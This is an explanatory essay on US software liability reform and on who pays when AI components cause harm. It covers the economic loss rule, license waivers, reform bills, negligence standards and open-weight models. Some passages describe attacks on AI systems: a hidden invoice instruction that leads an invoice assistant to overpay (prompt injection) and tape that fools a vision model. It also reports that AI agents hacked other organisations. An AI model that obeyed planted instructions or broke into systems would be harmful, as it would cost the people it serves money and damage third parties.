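# Software vendor liability reform and who pays when an AI component causes harm

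## Why software makers seldom pay for the harm their products cause

Software liability is the legal responsibility of software vendors for harm that flaws in their products cause. Vendors include businesses that sell software, license it or run it as an online service. In the United States, a vendor may have to pay damages when its code injures someone, but it rarely has to pay when the harm is only financial. Most harm from bad software is financial, such as lost trading days, the cost of cleaning up after a data breach, or a ransom to get files back.

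A bug is any flaw that makes software behave in a way its developer did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit to read, alter or block data or systems. Either can be very costly. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers inserted destructive code, now known as NotPetya, into accounting software from the Ukrainian firm Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed update that crashed computers worldwide, though no attacker was involved. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, puts the losses at roughly $10 billion in each case.

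### The economic loss rule

People usually seek compensation for an accident by suing for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. American courts readily apply negligence to physical harm, but under the economic loss rule, a negligent party is usually not liable for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, states that there is "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss on another". Juries normally decide whether a defendant was careless, but the judge decides whether it owed a duty at all, and can therefore end the case before anyone examines how the vendor tested its code.

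Courts give two reasons for the rule, depending on who is suing whom. When the parties are strangers, courts worry that liability would have no limit. If a bad update grounds an airline, the airline loses fares, its passengers miss meetings, hotels lose bookings and caterers throw away food. It is hard to say where a court should stop counting these losses, and paying for all of them could bankrupt even a rich company over a brief oversight.

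The reasoning is different when the buyer and seller have a contract, because they could have agreed in advance on what happens if the product fails. A buyer who can later sue in negligence gets protection it never paid for. The Supreme Court gave the standard statement of this view in a 1986 case about malfunctioning ship turbines, observing that commercial parties "may set the terms of their own agreements".

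Neither reason for blocking claims for economic loss is specific to software, but the rule leaves software users unusually unprotected. A careless truck maker will cause some crashes as well as some mere repair bills, so the rule removes only part of its liability. Most freestanding software controls nothing physical. It can shut down a computer, expose records or delete them, and nearly all the resulting harm is financial. As Musser argues, the rule therefore comes close to immunity for the makers of such software.

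The rule varies from state to state. Florida applies it only to cases about products. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court in Minnesota reviewed eleven states' versions early in the case and found that in six of them the rule did not, on its face, bar the claims. The ruling shows that this first barrier does not block every claim, but it only indirectly helps someone suing a vendor, because Target was the hacked company and had not supplied the software.

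### Contract terms

Software vendors use license terms to avoid much of the liability they would otherwise face. A typical license disclaims implied warranties, which are unwritten promises that courts treat as part of a sale, such as that the goods are fit for ordinary use. It may also disclaim liability in tort, which includes negligence, or cap the amount the vendor could owe. Courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate them. An enforceable waiver can in principle cancel other duties too, including the duty to avoid physical injury.

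The two barriers are hard to reconcile. A court rejects the negligence claim because the buyer could have bargained for protection, then enforces a standard form that most buyers had no chance to negotiate. This is fair enough for a large bank that negotiates its software contracts line by line, but the reason for rejecting the negligence claim does not hold for a dental practice that simply clicked "I agree".

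### What near-immunity leaves in place

Musser collects three cases in which software was blamed for physical harm, and the courts accepted that each was the kind of harm a person can sue over. In Washington state, a software flaw made a heart monitor malfunction and burn a patient's heart. In Alabama, a computer chip in a truck's fuel system caused the truck to stall in an open intersection. In South Carolina, the software in a baby monitor failed to sound the alarm, and the child died. But the baby monitor claim failed because the expert evidence about the software was too weak, so a claimant with a physical injury must still prove what went wrong inside the code. By contrast, if a comparable error in a hospital's billing system wiped out a month of invoices, the hospital would usually have no negligence claim.

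The code in those cases was closely tied to a physical product, which is typical of the software claims that courts have allowed. Even without such a tie, a vendor that lies about its product can face a claim for fraud, because the economic loss rule covers only unintentional harm. A vendor that expressly promises secure or working software can face a claim for breach of contract, but few vendors make such a promise. A 2008 survey of the case law, which Musser cites, found no reported decision that clearly held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

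The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what public companies tell investors, have also penalized companies over poor security. But their cases are sporadic and don't compensate injured customers, and their powers are uncertain. In 2024 a federal court let the SEC pursue the software company SolarWinds for misleading statements about its security, but rejected the agency's argument that existing statutes required the company to have good security.

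### The economic case for making vendors pay

The case for reform begins with buyers' inability to judge how carefully software was written. A customer can easily compare two accounting programs on price, speed and features, but often won't find out which has the more careful code until something breaks. Over time the market rewards the qualities buyers can observe, because a vendor that spends heavily on security has trouble charging for it, while a rival that skips the work can sell for less or ship sooner.

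The other half of the argument concerns who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a flaw has a one-in-five chance of costing each of 5,000 customers $1,000. The expected loss is $1 million, so if the vendor could find and fix the flaw for $200,000, it should. But a vendor that owes its customers nothing compares the $200,000 only with the sales it might lose through a bad reputation, which may be worth much less. The customers cannot fix the flaw themselves because they do not have the source code, and 5,000 separate defenses would cost far more than one repair. Liability makes the vendor count the $1 million as its own loss. The same logic can count against a customer that leaves a free patch uninstalled for a year, since that customer could have prevented the loss at little cost.

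The main reply is that businesses can already price this risk by contract. A customer with a lot to lose can demand a warranty, pay extra for a higher cap on the vendor's liability, buy insurance or choose another supplier, while one with little to lose can buy the cheap product and accept the risk. On this view, a law that makes every vendor cover every loss forces all customers to buy insurance through the price of their software, even those who would prefer cheaper software without it. Customers also differ in ways a vendor cannot control. For example, the same crash costs a customer without backups far more than one who keeps them.

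This argument works well for large customers with lawyers. It is weaker when the vendor offers the same contract to everyone, and weaker still when buyers cannot estimate the risk and so cannot sensibly price it. It does not apply to people who never had a contract with the vendor, such as patients whose records a hospital's software leaks. Reformers have more difficulty answering the courts' concern about liability to strangers, because a single flaw can affect every user of a program on the same day. Almost everyone in the debate also accepts that some errors are inevitable. These are reasons to limit liability carefully, but they hardly justify leaving it near zero.

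### The reform effort, 2020 to 2026

Legal scholars have made this case for decades, with little effect on courts or legislatures. Official interest grew with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to draft a national strategy against cyber threats. In March 2020 the Commission proposed a law that would make "final goods assemblers" of software, hardware and firmware liable for damage from incidents that exploit known and unpatched vulnerabilities. The proposal was modest, because an assembler would have owed nothing for a flaw that nobody had discovered or for a bug that caused damage without an attacker.

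In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration argued that market forces had failed, and that vendors who disclaim liability by contract have less reason to design for security or to test before release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the administration wanted legislation that would stop software makers from shifting liability to users by contract and would set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk settings. Responsibility would fall on those best able to prevent harm, rather than on end users or on volunteers whose open-source code ends up in commercial products. In exchange, vendors that followed specified practices for developing and maintaining their products securely would get a safe harbor, which would protect them from some or all liability. The administration published no bill text with the strategy, and by late 2025 the law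 had changed little.

President Trump's second administration reversed a Biden-era effort to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the federal government. On 6 March 2026, it released a new strategy of a few pages. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) mentions liability once, without explanation, in a passage on regulation where the administration promises to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry globally".

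The words "address liability" could mean more liability for vendors or less. The rest of the passage is about reducing the burden on industry, which suggests less. Lawyers have read the document similarly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) contrasts the 2023 plan to shift liability to software providers with the new text, which avoids any talk of increased liabilities for American companies. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) also treats the new strategy as a departure from the earlier policy. Still, one can read too much into two words in a document that *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as "more a statement of goals than a strategy". The administration was still withholding its implementation plan when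 CSIS published that comment.

Nine months on, the administration does not appear to have published an explanation of what it meant. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security relies on voluntary cooperation with industry and, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, expressly disclaims any authority to license AI models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was responsible for carrying out the strategy, but his office has about 85 staff and few powers of its own (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). In October he warned against overregulating AI (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). By 19 November he was leaving the government, having clashed with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving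 the government*). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is filling the post for now.

Congress has been more active, with proposals that would expand AI companies' liability and, in one case, also override state laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, have broken into other organisations' computers this year. Senators who support liability argue that it would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A House Democrat has proposed a draft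 bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Other proposals would protect companies. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, criticizes a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend the liability protections in a law on sharing information about cyber threats. Those protections lapse on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the industries want them to run through 2035.

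The bills that would add liability are all about AI. Ordinary software vendors were the target in 2020 and 2023 but now get little attention in Washington. The European Union, by contrast, will apply strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to all software, including AI, from 9 December 2026.

### Where AI fits

A liability law for software would reach AI developers without a separate theory because, as Musser notes, nothing in the definition of software requires a program to give the same output every time. AI does, however, lengthen the chain of firms between the person who made the mistake and the person harmed by it.

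A wholesaler might use an AI assistant to read and pay its suppliers' invoices. The model provider is the firm that trained the underlying model and supplies it to others. The integrator is the firm that built that model into an invoice-processing product. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished AI system in its own work or with its own customers. The model inside the product is an AI component, which means a model, or a service built on one, that forms part of a larger product or system. One company can hold two or all three of these roles.

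Suppose the assistant pays $10,000 on an invoice for $1,000. If it misread the figure, it is a faulty component, one that causes harm through its own error with no attacker involved. If it followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in the invoice, it is a compromised component, one that causes harm because an attacker tampered with it or manipulated it. CrowdStrike's update was a faulty component, and the Linkos accounting software was a compromised one. The wholesaler has lost $9,000 either way, but the legal questions differ. With a faulty component, a court would ask whether better training or testing would have caught the error. With a compromised one, it must also ask how far a firm has to guard against other people's crimes, and which of the three firms could have stopped this one.

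Under present American law the wholesaler would probably recover little in either case, because its loss is purely financial and the economic loss rule restricts such claims. Courts give two reasons for the rule, and each protects a different firm in the chain. The integrator has a contract with the wholesaler, so it can rely on the contract's terms and on the courts' view that businesses should bargain for their own protection. The model provider may have no contract with the wholesaler, in which case it can rely on the courts' fear of unlimited liability to strangers.

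A lawmaker who wants a different result has several decisions to make. The sections below discuss them in the order a drafter would face them, starting with which flaws, losses and claimants the law should cover.

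## Decide which flaws, losses and claimants the law covers

A law that makes software vendors pay for harm needs limits. A drafter can set them through the standard of care, which determines how carefully a vendor must work, or through the scope of the vendor's duty, which determines which flaws it must guard against, which losses it must pay for, and who can claim. A vendor owes nothing for harm outside that scope, however careless it was. Musser argues that reformers have put most of their effort into the standard of care and settled the scope in passing.

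*Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reviews 123 articles and other writings from 1967 to 2023. The sample is not representative, but it gives a rough picture of the debate. Some 89 of the pieces discuss which kinds of harm should create liability. The survey is limited to cybersecurity, so it does not show how many writers would also extend liability to bugs that do damage without an attacker.

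The survey also found that reformers have different goals. Fifty-six pieces endorse compensating victims, 41 endorse pushing vendors toward better security, and 25 endorse both. A drafter who mainly wants compensation will favor a wide scope, while one who mainly wants safer software can leave some victims uncompensated, as long as careless vendors still have to pay enough to deter them.

### Vulnerabilities only, or all bugs

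Most American proposals cover security vulnerabilities but not other bugs. Musser tests that choice against NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, which were about equally costly.

The state-backed hackers behind NotPetya spent months inside their victims' networks, and Linkos Group's customers received the destructive code as a routine update. Musser thinks Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such a well-resourced opponent.

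On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security program, Falcon Sensor, and crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, Computer Weekly reported. No attacker was involved. Passengers spent the weekend in airports, and hospitals had to reschedule surgeries, according to Harvard Law School. The company appears to have rushed the update without testing it properly. The security experts Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argued that it could have avoided a major failure by sending the update to 1 percent of users first, then 10 percent, then everyone.

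Yet Musser points out that most proposals would expose Linkos to liability and spare CrowdStrike. He is clearly right about CrowdStrike. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) turns the Commission's 2020 plan into a bill that covers only incidents that a vulnerability caused or enabled. Reformers still cite the CrowdStrike outage, and The Record listed it alongside several cyberattacks as evidence that the world depends on poorly written code.

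The claim about Linkos is less certain. The Solarium bill covers a vulnerability only if the vendor knew about it, someone had reported it to the vendor, or a public database had disclosed it. Even then, the vendor meets the standard of care if it releases a patch within 90 days. Linkos would therefore be liable only if the weakness met one of those conditions and the company failed to fix it in time.

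Musser also objects on technical grounds that nobody can reliably sort vulnerabilities from other bugs. A bug that makes a database display an error message after an odd input is also a vulnerability if someone can shape the input to reveal or erase records. Some bugs are vulnerabilities only in certain system configurations, and others become vulnerabilities years later, when someone finds a way to exploit them.

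It can be just as hard to say which losses a vulnerability has caused. In 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging tool that as many as 93 percent of cloud servers used. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, work that was necessary whether or not a hacker got in. Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to 50 percent. Customers sued for negligence, and the court dismissed the claim under the economic loss rule. If Congress abolished that rule for software without specifying which losses the law covers, courts would have to guess whether losses like these counted.

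His doctrinal objection is that American courts seldom make one party pay for another's crime, and usually do so because the crime was foreseeable. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*, the court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant after the landlord had stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults in the building's common areas. Manufacturers have mostly escaped such liability. Courts have rejected product claims over hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used, fertilizer that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that a poisoner tampered with.

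A law that covers only vulnerabilities would also be odd because it would make a vendor pay for a hacker's damage but not for the same damage from its own mistake. The landlord in *Kline*, by contrast, would already have been liable for carelessly injuring a tenant itself. Musser compares such a law to making carmakers pay pedestrians hit by reckless drivers but not drivers hurt when the car malfunctions. He accepts that Congress can create an odd duty if it wants to.

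The incentive objection is harder for legislators to ignore. Suppose a vendor is nearing the bill's 90-day deadline with a half-tested patch. Releasing it now would cost customers an expected $3 million in crashes, while testing it for another month would cost them an expected $1 million in losses from hackers. The customers would be better off waiting, but a vulnerability-only law makes the vendor pay for the hacks and not the crashes, so the vendor releases the patch. National security officials, the main institutional advocates of liability, might prefer that result if foreign spies were using the vulnerability.

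Defenders of a narrow law can reply that attackers make a flaw more dangerous because they search for it, can hit every user at once, and may use it for espionage or sabotage. Buyers are also better able to judge ordinary unreliability. Lawfare's *Bad Code* observes that people tolerate defective software because it works most of the time and reaches them sooner, with more features. They can learn from experience whether they accept that trade-off, but a security hole stays hidden until someone exploits it. The law also needs a limit. Jim Dempsey, who wrote one of the most detailed proposals, wants liability only for "some especially consequential" flaws.

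This reply works best for leaked data. Musser concedes that data exposure usually involves someone who set out to get the data, whereas a plain bug can corrupt records or shut down a system as well as a hacker can. The reply works badly for outages, because an airline with no working computers loses the same money whether a bug or a hacker caused the failure. A drafter who wants a narrow law would do better to list the events it covers than to rely on the word "vulnerability". The law could cover exploited vulnerabilities and crashes caused by updates that a vendor installs remotely on its customers' machines. That would cover CrowdStrike and remove much of the incentive to rush out a bad patch.

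### When the flaw is in an AI component

AI makes it even harder to distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. Exploiting a vulnerability normally means getting around a formal security barrier, such as a password check, but many attacks on AI involve no such barrier. For example, researchers made a vision model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting a few pieces of tape on the sign. An input designed to cause this kind of error is called an adversarial example.

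If a self-driving car crashed because of the tape, Musser would readily call the misreading a bug, since the developer failed to anticipate the situation, but he is unsure whether it is also a vulnerability. Legal scholars are also unsure whether such an attack breaks the main federal anti-hacking law. Musser cites a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that suggests adversarial examples are not bugs.

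The same problem arises if the wholesaler's invoice assistant follows an instruction hidden by a fraudster, an attack known as prompt injection. The fraudster has stolen no password, and the assistant already has permission to read and pay invoices. If a vulnerability has to be a way around a barrier, the assistant may not have one. DFRLab, however, counts code that is open to prompt injection as insecure. The Solarium bill takes its definition from a 2015 statute, under which a vulnerability is anything that could help someone defeat a security control. Lawyers could argue over whether training a model to ignore hidden instructions is a security control.

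If the assistant misreads the amount, the wholesaler recovers nothing under a law that covers only vulnerabilities. Even under a law that covers all bugs, the wholesaler may not recover, because the vendor can argue that it expected occasional misreadings and that the model was working normally. When a user and a developer disagree about whether a behavior is an error, Musser would ask whose expectation was more reasonable, which depends partly on their contract. A vendor that sold the assistant for unattended payments would have a weaker case than one that told customers to check every payment.

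If the law covered only vulnerabilities, an AI vendor could defend itself by arguing that the model made the error without an attack. The wholesaler would have to find the hostile text to have any claim. For AI, it is simpler to define the covered event by what the system did, such as paying the wrong amount, and to consider the attacker's part when deciding whether the vendor took enough care.

### Which losses count

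Injury and property damage are the easiest losses to include, because American courts already allow negligence claims for them. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) considers starting with software in medical devices or autonomous vehicles, where people can get hurt but mass harm is less likely. He thinks this would not be enough. Starting there would also do little about the financial losses that prompted the calls for reform.

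Harm to data is harder to classify. Deleting a file is like breaking property, but a leaked file is still intact, so the harm is the cost of warning people, any fraud that follows and a loss of privacy that is hard to price. The Solarium bill treats harm to data as economic loss, while the EU's new rules cover some destroyed data but not purely financial loss.

Most writers in DFRLab's sample who take a position would cover both physical and economic harm. The Solarium bill also covers both, but it counts economic loss only above $75,000. The studies DFRLab cites put the median cost of a cyber incident between $50,000 and $250,000. If the lower figure is right, more than half of incidents would fall below the threshold. The wholesaler's $9,000 loss would fall below it in either case, as would almost any individual's loss from a data leak.

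The threshold exists because drafters, like judges, fear unlimited liability. In his article on overexposure, Musser divides the danger into three parts. The two familiar ones are that software risk is correlated, since one flaw can hit every user at once, and that it cascades to strangers. The third is that the risk is concentrated, because a few firms dominate many software markets. Four companies have more than half the market for the kind of security software CrowdStrike sells, and CrowdStrike alone has about 20 percent. Bankrupting it would leave its customers with fewer ways to protect themselves.

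New York's highest court faced a similar combination in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, after a tenant fell on the stairs during a blackout. The power company, Con Edison, had been grossly negligent, but the court held that the company owed a duty only to customers it had contracts with. The landlord paid for the electricity on the stairs, so the tenant could not recover from Con Edison. The case shows that courts may deny recovery even for a physical injury when they fear a flood of claims.

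The Solarium bill also caps damages at 15 percent of the vendor's annual revenue. Its wording suggests that the cap applies to each lawsuit separately, which would protect vendors very little. When SolarWinds was hacked in 2020, 425 of the Fortune 500 companies used its software. If each had sued and won the maximum, the damages would have totaled 6,375 percent of SolarWinds' annual revenue. But if a single cap covered all claims together, the first few victims to win in court could take all the money.

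Musser proposes letting the vendor move every claim into one mandatory class action. A judge would divide a fixed share of the vendor's annual profits among all the victims, and large companies could not opt out to pursue bigger awards alone.

One objection to any liability cap is that the law should not subsidize a product whose price cannot cover the harm it causes, since that product may do more harm than good. Musser answers that losses from cyberattacks are unusually hard to predict and likely to strike many customers at once. This is persuasive for an attack by a foreign government but less so for an untested update, because the vendor decides when to release the update and how many machines receive it first.

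### Who can claim

If the law covers financial loss, the drafter must also decide whose losses count. Letting everyone sue would compensate the most victims but allow the cascade of claims that courts fear. Limiting suits to direct customers would prevent that cascade, and the Solarium bill comes close to this limit. The bill lets an "end user" sue but does not define the term. The defendant is the "final goods assembler", which Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes as the one legal entity attached to the finished product that enters a license agreement with the end user.

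Musser prefers a rule of near-privity. Privity is the direct relationship between the parties to a contract, and near-privity adds a few outsiders close to it. He takes the idea from professional malpractice, where a careless lawyer can be liable to a client for purely financial loss despite the economic loss rule. The Restatement of Torts explains this exception by noting that professionals tend to promise careful effort rather than results, and that most clients cannot check the work. Much the same is true of software vendors and their customers. The law also disfavors contracts in which professionals disclaim liability for malpractice, so this model would weaken the standard waivers in software licenses.

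An outsider could sue only if the professional had a financial interest in the work and did it for the benefit of a limited group that included the outsider. The outsider must also have lost money by relying on the work in a transaction that the professional intended to influence. Musser suggests, for example, that law graduates might be able to sue the developer of faulty software that a state agency used to report bar exam results.

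| Person with a financial loss | Everyone harmed can sue | Only direct customers can sue | Near-privity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline that licensed the failed software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law graduate who received a wrong exam result | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Shopper whose data leaked from a retailer's software | Yes | No | Usually no |
| Hotel that lost bookings when flights stopped | Yes | No | No |

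The shopper is the most troubling exclusion. Musser replies that the retailer's claim would still give the vendor a reason to take care, because the retailer's costs far exceed any one shopper's. Data breaches cost businesses $4.88 million on average. The retailer's claim may preserve much of the deterrence, but the shopper still gets nothing from the vendor. Musser also acknowledges that near-privity would not prevent enormous judgments against a vendor with thousands of direct customers.

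Such a rule would probably require legislation. According to The Texas Lawbook, American courts have almost universally rejected the idea of software malpractice. Programmers need no license, and most work for large companies, whereas malpractice liability normally falls on individuals. The Texas Lawbook predicts that pressure on courts will grow as AI takes over work for which human professionals are already liable.

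Near-privity would leave large gaps in liability along an AI supply chain. The wholesaler could sue the integrator that sold it the invoice assistant, but probably not the model provider, which built a general-purpose model for a huge number of unknown users. People who lost money because of an AI agent they never used would usually have no claim.

A drafter can, however, let different people sue for different losses. Strangers can already sue over most injuries and property damage, and a new law could keep that rule while requiring near-privity for financial loss. This would mainly leave out people whose data leaked. Including them would bring back some of the fear of unlimited liability, since one leak can affect millions.

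### Open-source code and open-weight models

Open-source software is code that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute, usually for free and with no promise about its quality. Volunteers write much of it. Open-source code makes up more than 80 percent of most modern applications, according to *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software* (Meyers and Gibert, 2024).

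Most reformers would not make open-source developers liable. None of the 123 pieces in DFRLab's sample endorses doing so, although only nine mention the question. DFRLab argues that the threat of lawsuits would drive away volunteers, including those who contribute security fixes, and that a court could struggle to choose a defendant among hundreds of contributors. Schneier, in *Software Liabilities and Free Software*, adds that the writer and user of free software have no business relationship, so there is no contract on which to base liability. A near-privity rule would also exempt these developers, as would the Solarium bill, which excludes products "created without mechanisms for monetization".

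Meyers and Gibert oppose a complete exemption for open source, though as Musser reads them, they would impose liability only on people who intentionally distribute malicious code. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) goes further and argues for making some open-source developers liable. Choi points to the exponential rise in attacks through the software supply chain and doubts that current technical tools and self-governance will do much to stop them.

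DFRLab suggests regulating the companies that use open-source code instead. The developers of Log4j would then owe nothing, but a company that sold a product containing it would have to choose the code carefully and keep it up to date. The EU's new strict liability rules, in its Product Liability Directive, take a similar approach by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such code into a commercial product is still liable if the code makes the product defective. The exemption does not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

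Open-weight models are a difficult case for these rules. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that liability should not depend on openness at all. He therefore thinks critics, who have mostly disputed whether these models deserve to be called open source, are having the wrong argument. He compares the open-source exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from paying for the harm they did.

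Choi's comparison is convincing for a model from a large company. A court could easily identify the company as the defendant, and the company has paid staff, so no volunteers would be at risk. It may also release the weights to attract customers to its other services. Programmers can often correct a bad line in open-source code, but nobody can read a model's weights and repair them in the same way. However, a developer cannot recall weights it has released or control how others alter them. Universities and hobbyists also publish models, and they resemble the volunteers whom the exemption was meant to protect.

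Commercial activity is therefore the better dividing line, though it will produce hard cases. For example, a company may give away a model's weights but charge for access to the model on its own servers. The directive would cover the free release only if it was part of the company's commercial activity, and no court has yet ruled on that. The Solarium bill would probably cover such a model, because the company created it with a way to make money. Until courts settle this, an integrator that builds on a free model should assume that it may be the only firm in the supply chain a victim can sue.

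## Set the standard a vendor must meet

Even when a law covers the flaw, the loss and the claimant, a court still has to decide whether the software was good enough. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey concludes that the question "How buggy is too buggy?" arises whether one starts from warranty, negligence, product liability or certification.

The competing answers are easiest to compare by applying them to a single flaw. An online payroll program might let employees download payslips from a folder on the vendor's server, and fetch whatever file the request names. If someone sends a name that begins with "../", the server moves up one folder, and the sender can reach files the vendor never meant to expose. Programmers call this path traversal, and they have long known how to prevent it.

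Suppose the flaw comes in two versions. In the plain version, the vendor does nothing to block such names. In the hidden version, the vendor blocks them, but an attacker can bypass the check with an unusual character encoding that works on only one server configuration. Either way, the attacker copies everyone's bank details, and the vendor's customers lose $5 million.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

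Under negligence, the vendor pays if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, see two advantages in this standard: it can fit developers of very different sizes, and lawsuits reveal information about how firms write software that is otherwise hard to get. But vendors cannot easily predict what a court will consider reasonable, so some will spend too much on caution and others will gamble on escaping liability.

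The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise comes from Judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he considered whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

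The following figures are invented. When the vendor is about to release the payroll program, there is a 4 percent chance that attackers will find and use a hidden flaw of this kind, causing a $5 million loss. Outside specialists would charge $300,000 to search the code and would find such a flaw three times in four. Hiring them would therefore lower the probability of harm by 3 percentage points, so P × L is 0.03 × $5 million, or $150,000. The search costs twice the expected loss it would prevent, so the vendor was not negligent to skip it, even though its customers went on to lose $5 million. If the flaw was instead plain enough for a $2,000 scanning tool to catch, the vendor was negligent on any plausible estimate of the risk.

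A programmer might fix the hidden flaw in an afternoon once somebody points it out, so the cost of repair hardly matters here. Musser argues that this is typical of software, where the hard decision is how much effort to put into finding flaws.

Bambauer and Teplinsky note that there is little good data on which practices improve code, or by how much, so each side's experts can offer a different value for P in the formula. Dempsey objects in an interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), that a jury may state only that a product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant owes, so the next vendor learns very little from the verdict. He thinks it would take decades to work out a standard this way.

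### What the FTC has treated as reasonable

Courts could draw on two decades of FTC arguments about reasonable security. DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), by Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin, examines 47 of the agency's cases from 2002 to 2024. R Street's *The Quest for Reasonable Security* counts 89 data-security cases since 2000. Wright and Hamin used a narrower sample, leaving out cases that relied on other statutes and those about physical theft, careless disposal or insiders.

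In 44 of the 47 cases, the FTC's complaint depended on whether the company's security was "reasonable". In twenty complaints, the FTC faulted companies for storing consumer data unencrypted, in seventeen for failing to deal with well-known vulnerabilities, in twelve for poor staff training and in eleven for inadequate testing. Nine involved SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. The FTC was still bringing such complaints in 2023.

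The FTC's arguments resemble the Hand formula without the numbers. Its lawyers cite expert warnings and earlier attacks to show that harm was foreseeable. They wrote in the complaint against the clothing company Guess that experts had been warning about attacks on web applications since at least 1997. They point to free or inexpensive tools to show that precautions were cheap. For example, they faulted the device maker TRENDnet for leaving login details unencrypted when free software to protect them had existed since 2008. They also cite the agency's own earlier complaints. In 2022 they told the alcohol marketplace Drizly that a complaint against Uber four years earlier had publicized the same mistakes.

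By this reasoning, the plain payroll flaw is clearly unreasonable, but the hidden one probably is not, unless experts had warned about that trick or a cheap tool would have caught it.

The FTC has also changed what it expects of companies as knowledge improved. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, it faulted companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 it advised organisations to rethink that practice because research suggested it did not improve security. Multifactor authentication, which requires an extra proof of identity such as a code from a phone, appears only in complaints from 2022 onward.

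This record is useful guidance, but it is not settled law. Nearly all the companies settled, so judges seldom tested the FTC's view. When the medical laboratory LabMD challenged the agency's order against it, a federal appeals court threw the order out in 2018, objecting to its "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The FTC then wrote more specific orders, and twelve of the next fourteen required penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the company's systems. Many of the 47 companies were also guarding their own customers' data rather than supplying software. The orders against device makers such as HTC America and TRENDnet are a better model for vendors, since they cover secure design, testing and handling bug reports from outsiders.

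### Judging the product instead of the vendor's conduct

The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky prefer product liability. Under their test, as quoted by Bambauer and Teplinsky, a court would ask whether the vendor "could have and should have" chosen another design, given the dangers it could discover and the options it had. The claimant would not have to reconstruct who decided what inside the company, and the vendor could not avoid liability just by showing that it followed industry standards or kept a record of its efforts.

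This test works well for the plain payroll flaw, because a program that checks file names was an obvious and cheap alternative. It works less well for the hidden version, where the safer design is the same program with a slightly better check, which also costs almost nothing. If the court asks only whether a cheap, safer design was possible, the vendor is liable for nearly every bug. If the court also asks whether the vendor could have known about the flaw, it must decide how much the vendor should have spent searching for it, which is the question in the Hand formula. Musser concludes that in software the defect test becomes an inquiry into conduct.

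He is right about ordinary bugs, but he allows for exceptions. Intel, for example, had to choose between speed and security when it patched its processors. A court can compare a faster design with a more secure one without asking how hard anyone looked for the problem.

Under strict liability, the vendor pays for harm from a defect whether or not a reasonable search would have found it, which avoids a dispute about the search. The European Union's new rules take this approach and define a defect as a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect.

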